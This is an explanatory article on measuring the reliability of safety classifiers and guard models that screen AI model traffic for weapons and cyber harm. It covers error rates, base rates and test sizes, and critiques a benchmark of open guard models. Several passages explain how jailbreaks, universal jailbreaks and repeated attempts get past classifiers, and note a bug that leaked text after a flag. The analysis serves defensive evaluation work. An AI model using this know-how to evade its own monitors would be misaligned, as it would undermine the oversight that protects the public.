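# How reliable are the safety classifiers that guard frontier AI models?

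## What safety classifiers do and how their mistakes are counted

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, for harm and can block them. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, run these classifiers alongside the *main model*, which answers the user. The best-documented classifiers cover a few subjects in which a model could help someone cause large-scale damage, mainly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

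Developers also train the main model to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting that get a guarded system to give help it should withhold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a survey of safeguards by an association of leading developers, separates refusal training, which changes the model itself, from filters and classifiers, which are added around the model and don't change its parameters. It notes that jailbreaks can get past refusal training, that classifiers can misinterpret the rules their developers gave them, and that filters can block legitimate scientific questions.

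A classifier can err by letting a harmful exchange through or by stopping a harmless one. Its reliability depends on both error rates. Neither is easy to measure, because harmful requests are rare and the people who send them often disguise them.

### The path of a request

Suppose a biology student asks a chatbot why her bacterial culture keeps dying. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design from the AI company Anthropic that uses two classifiers. An *input classifier* scores the question. If the score is low, the main model answers one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and an *output classifier* rescores the growing text after each token. Once a score passes a set limit, the system cuts the answer off, though the student may already have read half of it. Holding every answer back until it is complete would prevent this, but it would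 make chat and coding tools slow to use.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a process with more steps. A fast classifier decides only whether the conversation touches one of two sensitive areas, biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower language model works out which category of threat the answer falls under, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. In this arrangement, called a *cascade*, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more. For the two more capable models of the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the main model's internal activity while it writes. When one of these fires in a high-risk area, the text stops appearing on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content, and the answer then either resumes or ends.

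The student may therefore get her answer, the main model may decline to give one, or a classifier may block the exchange. Some systems respond to a block with a *fallback*, which hands the request to a less capable model. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interface reports both a classifier's block and the main model's refusal as a "refusal", although they are different events. Another field can name the classifier responsible, but it is sometimes empty, so an outsider who counts refusals can't always tell which layer produced them.

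A safeguard can fail even when its classifier works, because flagged text isn't always blocked. Sharma and colleagues report that during a test of Anthropic's early system, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the text.

### What each kind of classifier reads

An input classifier reads only the request. It can stop an exchange before the main model has written anything, but it has to predict what the answer will contain. An output classifier reads only the answer, so it can catch harmful text whatever the request looked like, but it can misjudge an answer whose meaning depends on the question.

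An *exchange classifier* reads the answer together with the request that led to it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced Anthropic's pair of separate classifiers with a single exchange classifier after testers had exploited the gap between the two. Paid testers then found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older pair, and the new classifier used about 50% more compute. There is good reason to expect an improvement, but these counts are weak evidence of its size. If each query were equally likely to expose a serious weakness in either system, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about one time in four.

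A *guard model* is a safety classifier that its developer has released for others to use. It is usually a language model fine-tuned for the task, and it may check requests, answers or both. Outsiders can run a guard model themselves, whereas they can usually access a frontier developer's in-house classifier only through the finished product.

*Activation probes* do not read text at all. While the main model processes a conversation it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and a probe takes these as its input. In the simplest kind, the linear probe, the score is

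p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w a list of weights and b a constant, both learned in training, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The main model has already done the expensive part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that on Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model from Google, a probe that uses every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. The price of this economy is that a probe fits only one main model, so developers have to train a new one for each release.

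It is less clear whether probes are also harder to fool. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that they are, because attackers can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, warned that probes might do worse once attackers target them directly, because a probe is part of the model under attack. Anthropic has since tested a system containing a probe against more than 1,700 hours of attacks, with good results, but that system also included a conventional classifier, so the test does not show how well the probe would work alone.

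### From a written policy to a score

Anthropic's classifiers start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which content is allowed and which is not. The version for chemical weapons allows content explaining high-school chemistry and forbids content on purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues gave the rules to a language model that had not been trained to refuse, and it wrote requests in every category and then answers to them. Another model removed accidental refusals. The researchers created more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks, and they added ordinary harmless conversations. They then fine-tuned a language model on the labelled examples to make the classifier.

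The method lets a developer change the rules and retrain quickly, but the classifier learns to tell harmful from harmless content largely from invented examples. Real users write differently from those examples, and attackers do so deliberately. A difference between the data used to train or test a classifier and the data it receives in use is called *distribution shift*.

The trained classifier produces a score, usually between 0 and 1, that can be read as the estimated probability that the content is harmful. When an answer is streamed, the classifier scores it repeatedly as it is written, and each score applies to the whole answer, including the part not yet written. One high score is enough to end the answer, so a brief spike on an odd word can block a harmless text, and a long answer has more chances of a spike than a short one. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem in their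 probes by averaging over 16 tokens during training, so that only a sustained run of suspicious tokens raises the score.

### Counting the mistakes

A classifier flags an exchange if its score is above a set value, called the *threshold*. Suppose experts review 1,000 exchanges and find that 10 are harmful. An imaginary classifier with a threshold of 0.5 sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
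|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 12 | 978 | 990 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Five measures follow from these four cells:

- *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 12 of 990, or about 1.2%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful, 8 of 20, or 40%.
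- The *base rate* is the share of all traffic that is harmful, 10 of 1,000, or 1%.
- The *flag rate* is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly, 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

The 12 false alarms look negligible as a false-positive rate, but they make up 60% of all flags, so precision is only 40%. Precision also depends on the base rate. If only one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, a million exchanges would contain 100 harmful ones. The classifier would flag 80 of these along with roughly 12,100 harmless exchanges, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

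The measures are tied together by a simple identity:

flag rate = recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate).

A developer can calculate the flag rate from its logs without knowing which exchanges were harmful, which is probably why it appears so often in publications. It sets an upper limit on false alarms but doesn't measure misses, since a classifier that flags nothing has a flag rate of zero however many harmful exchanges it lets through. Cunningham and colleagues define the flag rate as the proportion of queries refused, and report a rate of 0.05% over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's summary for general readers describes the same 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". These are different quantities, though they are almost equal if nearly all traffic is harmless.

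Every cell of the table also depends on what the developer's policy counts as harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks both clearly harmful content and dual-use content, which is useful for both research and weapons. To miss fewer harmful requests, the classifier also blocks a *safety margin* of requests that are very probably harmless. Anthropic counts blocks inside this margin as false positives, even though they are deliberate. But if the classifier blocks a virologist's legitimate dual-use question, that isn't counted as a false positive, because the policy covers dual-use content. Two developers with different policies could therefore report the same false-positive rate and inconvenience very different numbers of scientists.

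### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold makes the imaginary classifier flag more of everything, and raising it has the opposite effect. On the same 1,000 exchanges the results might be these:

| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 10) | Harmless flagged (of 990) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 81 | 90% | 8.2% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 12 | 80% | 1.2% | 40% |
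| 0.8 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 0.2% | 75% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches one more harmful exchange and stops 69 more harmless ones. The developer can't decide from statistics alone whether this trade-off is worthwhile, because it depends on how bad the missed exchange would have been.

Developers tend to set a limit on false positives and then get the best recall they can within it. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers. They kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while adding at most half a percentage point of false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and at most five points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Researchers who want to compare classifiers without choosing a single threshold plot recall against the false-positive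 rate at every threshold. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider only the part of this curve between 0.1% and 10% false positives, because a classifier with a higher rate would be of little use in a product.

A recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, since a system that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Both figures must also come from the same system. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues exposed to thousands of hours of *red teaming*, organised attempts to break a system, refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service Claude.ai. Their often-quoted figure of 0.38% additional refusals comes from a later system, which covered only chemical weapons and which those red teamers never attacked. The improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% when it covered the prototype's wider range of subjects. Most of the fall from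 44% therefore remains when the range of subjects is the same, but the threshold doesn't explain all of it. The researchers had also enlarged the list of harmless content and retrained the classifiers, and better training can raise recall and lower false positives at the same time.

### A miss, a compliant model and useful help

When a newspaper or a company reports that a safeguard has failed, it may mean that the classifier missed a harmful exchange, that the main model complied with a harmful request, or that the user obtained help that was useful for doing harm. These can happen separately. The main model may refuse a request that the classifier missed, or a classifier may block the answer after the main model has complied. Even if both fail, the answer may be too vague or too wrong for the user to act on.

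Most published figures measure just one of the three, and OpenAI's biology figures for GPT-5.6 are easy to confuse. OpenAI reports that its monitoring system, the classifiers around the model, has a recall of 94.8% on a deliberately difficult set of biology examples, but it gives no false-positive rate beside that figure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, it reports that 94.3% of responses to severe biology prompts were not unsafe. This second measurement leaves out the classifiers, so the two percentages are unrelated even though they are nearly equal. On a fixed set of severe biology jailbreaks, Sol's defence rate was only 10.3%, according to OpenAI's later system card for GPT-6 Astra. That figure appears to describe the main model's own resistance and not the whole safeguard, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists cybersecurity results that match the same table,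 59% for Sol and 91.5% for Astra, under improvements to the model layer.

Usefulness is the hardest of the three to measure, and the one that matters most for actual harm. Sharma and colleagues had a language model compare each answer with a list of key points drawn from an unguarded model's answers. In their red-teaming programme, they counted an attempt as successful if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model. When they replayed a sample of the red teamers' prompts to a model with no safety training, only about 16% produced a harmful answer by this standard. Ordinary refusal training lowered the figure to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. Roughly five in six of these prompts would therefore have yielded too little even with no safeguard in place, and a study that credited the classifiers with stopping all of them would greatly overstate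 the classifiers' effect. The grading also rewarded long, rambling answers for their volume, and the grader had trouble distinguishing common knowledge from practical instructions.

Another approach is to measure how much ability the main model loses under a jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. OpenAI combines the two measurements when it rates jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra. Testers establish how wide a range of forbidden requests a jailbreak opens up, and then how much it degrades the model's performance on them.

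When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers on recorded jailbreaks, they graded the complete answer for harm but counted the attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point. An attack flagged only near the end of the answer would count as stopped, even though most of the text would already have reached the user. The researchers note that their figures may therefore understate how often attacks succeed.

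## How much a test can show when harmful requests are rare

Suppose a developer has a far better classifier than the imaginary one in the tables above, with 95% recall and a 0.05% false-positive rate. It screens 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 5,095 | 9,994,905 | 10,000,000 |

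Only 95 of the 5,095 flags are correct, a precision of 1.9%, so about 53 of every 54 flags are false alarms. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 2.0%, while a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate would raise it to 16%.

The general relation is

precision / (1 − precision) = (recall / false-positive rate) × base rate / (1 − base rate).

This classifier's likelihood ratio, which is its recall divided by its false-positive rate, is 1,900. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools that predict violent reoffending, calculates how large this ratio must be for a flag to be right at least half the time. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the ratio must be at least 99,999, about fifty times this classifier's. The requirement follows from the definitions alone, so it applies to both neural networks and human judges.

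The base rate of one in 100,000 is an assumption, and the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can foresee unethical actions by AI agents, takes 8% as the share of malicious queries in real use. It calculates that only 44% of flags would then be correct for a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. At the same base rate, more than 99% of flags from the better classifier above would be correct. But the 8% covers all malicious queries, and the share that concerns chemical or biological weapons is presumably far smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes the base rates for such categories as contested and largely unmeasured.

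### Reviewing flags and banning users

Flags with a precision of 2% can still be useful to human reviewers. The classifier reduces the number of exchanges they would have to read to find a harmful one from about 100,000 to 54. Reviewing the 5,095 flags at five minutes each would take about 425 hours, which is feasible if 10 million exchanges are a month's traffic. Large services handle much more. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day, and one billion queries would produce about 500,000 false flags.

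Reviewers may also stop taking the flags seriously. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that detect computer break-ins. He imagined an installation that logged a million records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would make a third of the alarms false. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, which is roughly the precision in the example above. Axelsson wrote that at that point "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off", though this was his opinion and he had not measured it.

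An automatic ban needs much higher precision than an automatic block, because a wrongly banned user loses the whole service rather than one answer. If false flags were random, someone who sent 100 harmless messages a month would have about a 5% chance each month of being flagged at least once, so a rule that closed accounts at the first flag would soon ban many honest customers. For 95% of flags to be correct, at the same recall and base rate, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in two million. A developer could wait for several flags on the same account, but this helps less than it would if false flags were random, because a virologist whose ordinary work resembles forbidden content will set off the classifier repeatedly.

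### Why recall is harder to estimate than the false-positive rate

In a random sample of 100,000 exchanges, nearly all of them harmless, the classifier above would raise about 50 false alarms. Reviewers could find these by reading only the flagged exchanges, and could then place the false-positive rate between roughly 0.04% and 0.07%. The same sample would contain, on average, one harmful exchange, which is almost useless for estimating recall. To collect 300 harmful exchanges at random, reviewers would have to read about 30 million exchanges, including the unflagged ones, because the classifier may have missed some harmful exchanges.

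Developers therefore test recall on harmful requests that they have written or collected. Even if these requests resemble real ones, their number limits what the test can show.

Suppose a classifier misses none of n harmful cases. If its true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the probability of this clean result is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which a clean result would still occur one time in twenty:

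(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. After 50 cases without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. Supporting a claim of 99% recall takes about 300 cases without a miss (exactly 299), and a claim of 99.9% takes about 3,000. If the classifier misses one case, supporting the 99% claim takes 473 cases.

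A test also needs more cases when a developer tries several versions of a classifier on them and keeps the top scorer, which may have won by luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) addresses this problem for classifiers made from a language model and written instructions. Its method divides the permitted chance of wrongly certifying a classifier among the candidate instructions. With 20 candidates and a total allowance of 5%, each would have to catch all of 597 harmful requests to support a claim of 99% recall.

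Kaur considers how strongly a clean result, meaning a test with no failures, favours the lower of two possible failure rates when one is half the other. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. On a test of that size, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower one. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot double the odds in favour of the lower rate if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for failures this rare, developers should stop enlarging benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

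Skilled attackers might supply some of the evidence. Suppose, as Kaur does, that an attack campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign would then provide about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% failure rate. An attack that works equally often on safe and unsafe systems would provide no evidence, however high its success rate. Kaur's figures are illustrative, and estimating them for a real red team would require a separate study.

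### Three hundred paraphrases of ten ideas

All these sample sizes assume independent cases. A tester might think of ten harmful requests and have a language model write 30 versions of each. A classifier that flags one version of a request will probably flag the other 29, so those 29 add little information.

Statisticians measure the loss by the *design effect*. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula as 1 + ρ(k − 1), where k is the average number of cases in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. For 300 paraphrases of ten ideas and no misses, the results are:

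| Correlation within a group | Design effect | Equivalent independent cases | 95% upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 26% |

A tester can't determine from a clean test which row applies, because every case has the same outcome and there is no variation from which to estimate the correlation. The usual standard error formula also fails, because it gives zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which count a group of perfectly correlated questions as a single observation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that such methods are unreliable when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

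Near-duplicates are common in real test sets. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared the 520 AdvBench prompts with one another and found that over 45% were nearly identical to another prompt. Under a looser standard of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of math problems. Kaur assumes that AdvBench's prompts are approximately independent, and so treats the set as large enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Given this much repetition, that assumption looks wrong, and AdvBench probably supports only a much weaker claim.

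### Exact intervals for a published result

When a test does turn up errors, the tester can calculate an exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval for the error rate. The upper end of a 95% interval is the error rate at which a test would turn up that many errors or fewer 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the rate at which it would turn up that many or more 2.5% of the time. If there are no errors, the lower end is zero, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that for rare harms it may take an enormous number of samples to raise it above zero.

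Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, tested a small input classifier. The test set contained Chinese legal and compliance questions, many of which mention crimes for innocent reasons, together with prompts that broke the rules. Exact intervals for the main result are:

| | Errors | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations missed | 6 of 369 | 1.63% | 0.60% to 3.51% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1 of 238 | 0.42% | 0.01% to 2.32% |

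Recall could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 96.5% to 99.4%. The false-positive rate is much less certain. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, its interval corresponds to between about 1,000 and about 232,000 false flags. Chen's own interval, calculated with a different formula, has almost the same upper end, 2.34%. To support a false-positive rate as low as 0.05%, a test would need about 6,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

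Even these intervals may be too narrow. Chen removed exact duplicates and 28 violations that appeared in both the training and test data, but paraphrases could remain. The intervals also apply only to prompts like those in the test. On SafetyBench-ZH, a broader Chinese test, the same model flagged 27% of the harmless questions, more than ten times the upper end of the interval. Chance cannot explain this difference, though Chen's conversion of that test from multiple-choice questions may explain some of it. Retraining with a mixture of other examples lowered the figure to about 20%.

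### Misses in traffic that nobody reviews

Testers know which requests in a prepared test are harmful, but in live traffic the developer knows this only for exchanges that someone has reviewed. If reviewers read only the 5,095 flagged exchanges in the example, they will learn the precision exactly but see none of the five misses. Recall calculated from the reviewed exchanges alone would be 100%.

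Medical researchers face the same difficulty when only patients with a positive test go on to a definitive examination. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls this partial verification bias, and says that leaving out the unexamined patients makes sensitivity, the medical term for recall, look too high. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a worked example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 people who have a scan, 100 have abnormal results, and biopsies of 75 of these find disease in 50. The other 400 have normal results, and biopsies of 40 find disease in 5. Among those who had a biopsy, the scan seems to have caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal results had a biopsy, so the 5 missed cases represent 50 among all 400. Three quarters of those with abnormal results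 had one, so the 50 cases found represent about 67. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The correction is very unstable when there are few misses. In the same example, finding two missed cases instead of five would have given a sensitivity of 77%, and finding one would have given 87%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. One more missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

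A developer could use the same correction by having people read a random sample of unflagged exchanges. In the example, a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none of the five misses. By the rule of three, that result would be compatible with harm in 0.03% of unflagged traffic, or about 3,000 missed exchanges, and so with a recall of only 3%. To establish a recall of at least 90%, reviewers would have to read about 2.4 million unflagged exchanges and find nothing harmful. At a minute each, this would take 40,000 hours. A sample that large would probably include at least one of the five misses, so the review would probably fail to confirm the claim even though it is true.

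If most misses score just below the classifier's threshold, reviewers can read fewer exchanges by dividing the unflagged traffic into bands by score and reading a larger share of the high-scoring bands. They must then weight what they find, so that if they read one-tenth of a band, each harmful exchange they find in it counts as ten. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, which concerns software that identifies patients from medical records, warns that samples enriched with likely positives give inaccurate results without such an adjustment.

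Suppose three of the five misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges and the other two are among the next 100,000. Reviewers read all of the top band, a tenth of the next band, and 10,000 exchanges from the rest, for a total of 30,000. They will most likely find only the first three misses and estimate recall at 97%. If they also find one of the other two, it counts as ten because they read only a tenth of that band, and the estimate falls to 88%. The true figure is 95%, so either estimate is tolerable.

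The lowest band is more worrying. Even if reviewers read 10,000 exchanges from it and find them all harmless, the unread exchanges could still include nearly 3,000 misses, and a well-disguised request is likely to have a very low score. Sampling by score is therefore a good way to find borderline mistakes but a poor way to find successful jailbreaks.

### What repeated attempts do

A person who is blocked can try again. If each attempt has an independent probability p of getting past the classifier, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

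1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a miss rate p of 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful request through in 100 independent attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. The rule of three comes from the same calculation, so a test of 300 harmful requests that finds no misses is just large enough to rule out a miss rate of 1% with about 95% confidence.

The formula applies to one request at a time. If the success rate averages 1% but varies widely between requests, a smaller share of them will eventually succeed than the formula gives for that average. Suppose attempts succeed 2% of the time for half of all harmful requests and never for the other half. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts at each request only 43% will have succeeded. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this against records of repeated jailbreak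 attempts on 159 harmful requests. Each request followed the formula, but for most models the average success rate rose more slowly because a few requests almost never succeeded.

For the same reason, comparing methods on single attempts can be misleading. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two jailbreak methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The method that succeeded less often on a single attempt had the higher success rate by the fifteenth. They also used 100 attempts at each request to estimate how the probability of success varied between requests, then predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.7 percentage points, against 12 for a simpler method. Jones and colleagues made similar forecasts across different queries, using 900 queries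 to predict the risk from 90,000. Of their misuse forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their method assumes that later queries resemble the earlier ones and that attackers do not adapt.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because attackers adapt. Each block gives them a hint about what to change, and they can reuse any jailbreak that works. But a classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so resending a blocked request word for word achieves little unless the main model writes a different answer. The developer may also close the account or retrain the classifier before the hundredth attempt. The true probability can therefore be well above or well below 63%.

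The formula can also favour the developer, if a harmful project takes many exchanges and a single flag is enough to make someone review the account. A classifier that caught only 5% of harmful exchanges would have a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one in a series of 100, if its misses were independent. They would not be independent if the attacker had a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works on most or all harmful questions in a subject. A jailbreak that got one exchange past the classifier would probably get the other 99 past it too.

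## Benchmarks of publicly available guard models

Because these guard models are public, researchers have tested them much more widely than the classifiers inside commercial products. The largest public benchmarks contain tens of thousands of prompts, so sampling error is small unless many of the prompts are near-copies of each other. Results still differ between benchmarks because they define harm differently and contain different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts.

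### How researchers build and score a benchmark

Most benchmarks reuse older collections of prompts, such as real chatbot conversations, text from the web, or dangerous requests that researchers wrote to test whether models refuse. Human annotators or another automated classifier may label the prompts. Sometimes the label is based on the prompt's origin, so a request someone wrote to be harmful counts as harmful without further checking. Benchmark designers usually make harmful prompts far more common than they are in real traffic, often around half of all items, so that they have enough cases to estimate recall.

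Testers then need a threshold for classifying content as unsafe. Many guard models answer only "safe" or "unsafe", and testers usually accept that answer. This means they also accept the developer's balance between misses and false alarms, which differs greatly between models.

The usual summary score is *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

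It ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if both parts are high. But very different classifiers can have the same F1. Suppose two imaginary models each screen 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts:

| | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 | 0 | 60% | 100% | 0.75 |
| Model B | 1,000 | 667 | 100% | 60% | 0.75 |

Model A misses 400 harmful prompts and never bothers an innocent user. Model B misses nothing and blocks two-thirds of the harmless prompts.

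F1 also depends on the share of harmful prompts in the test. A classifier that flags everything scores 0.67 if half the prompts are harmful, but only 0.13 if 7% are. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore worse than flagging everything on the first dataset but much better on the second. Accuracy, the share of all prompts sorted correctly, can make a poor classifier look good when harmful prompts are rare. If 1% of prompts are harmful, a classifier that flags nothing is 99% accurate.

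### Fourteen guard models on 79,331 prompts

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guard models on 79,331 prompts from four public datasets. About 55% of the prompts were harmful. They ranked the models by recall because they considered missing a harmful prompt worse than flagging a harmless one. They reported precision but not false-positive rates, so the rates below are calculated from their figures.

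| Guard model | Parameters | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4 billion | 84.0% | 46% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron Safety | 8 billion | 77.3% | 31% | 0.76 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 73.8% | 33% | 0.73 |
| MD-Judge | 7 billion | 70.9% | 31% | 0.72 |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 68.8% | 25% | 0.73 |
| DynaGuard | 8 billion | 66.6% | 24% | 0.71 |
| DuoGuard | 0.5 billion | 63.6% | 24% | 0.69 |
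| EthicalEye | 270 million | 60.3% | 36% | 0.64 |
| PoliteGuard | 110 million | 58.7% | 54% | 0.58 |
| GuardReasoner | 3 billion | 51.1% | 22% | 0.60 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45.5% | 12% | 0.59 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33.3% | 11% | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9% | 7% | 0.38 |
| MetaHateBERT | 110 million | 15.8% | 10% | 0.25 |

Qwen Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the highest recall, 83.97%, but it also flagged nearly half the harmless prompts. Nemotron Safety, from the chip maker NVIDIA, had recall seven percentage points lower but flagged 15 percentage points fewer of the harmless prompts, a tradeoff many developers would prefer. PoliteGuard, which Intel built to detect impoliteness, flagged harmful and harmless prompts at nearly the same rate, so its flags are almost no evidence that a prompt is harmful. Yet its F1 is about the same as that of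 Google's ShieldGemma, which does distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 0.71, which is higher than the scores of eight of the 14 models.

Size did not predict recall among these models. The two largest, from Meta and OpenAI, came near the bottom, and some very small models also did badly. Harsh and colleagues describe an inverse correlation between size and performance, but the correlation they calculate between size and recall is slightly positive (0.21) and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

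Qwen Guard can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and it ranked first because Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. Had they counted it as safe, the model's recall would have been 46.75% and it would have ranked tenth, but its false-positive rate would have fallen from 46% to about 7%. This choice amounts to moving a threshold, and the other models had no such adjustment. The ranking therefore reflects default settings as much as the models' ability to recognise harm.

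The labels are also a problem. About 85% of the prompts, including every harmless one, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text from the web. Harsh and colleagues labelled these prompts with scores from Perspective, an automated toxicity classifier, and counted anything above 0.5 as harmful. If a guard model classifies a borderline text differently from Perspective, it is marked wrong even if a human reader would agree with the guard model. The scores also average the toxicity of a prompt and its continuation, but the study tested guard models only on prompts, so some labels may depend on text that the models never received.

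The researchers repeated their analysis with other cut-offs, which helps separate borderline text from clear cases. Only 7,479 prompts scored 0.3 or less. Qwen Guard flagged about 25% of these and Nemotron about 9% (calculated from the published figures), so borderline text accounts for much of the false-positive rates in the table. Even 9% is far above the half a percentage point of added false positives that Sharma and colleagues allowed on ordinary conversations.

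Differences over what counts as harm also explain some of the misses. Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of the prompts from HarmBench and 93% of those from StrongREJECT, two sets of openly harmful requests. It caught only 22% of the toxic web text, which supplies nearly three-quarters of the harmful prompts, and 12% of the profanity prompts. A developer worried about dangerous instructions may not mind a classifier that misses profanity. Qwen Guard, which ranked first overall, caught only 55% of the StrongREJECT prompts, while the next four models each caught all of them.

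The benchmark's eight categories are violence, hate speech, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, harassment, profanity, threats and health misinformation. None of them covers weapons of mass destruction. Harsh and colleagues removed the terrorism and weapons items from BeaverTails, the largest human-labelled source, and the cybercrime items from HarmBench. Any questions about chemical or biological weapons among the 103 HarmBench prompts they kept make up at most 0.13% of the benchmark. The ranking therefore provides almost no evidence of how guard models perform on the subjects for which frontier developers have built their strictest classifiers.

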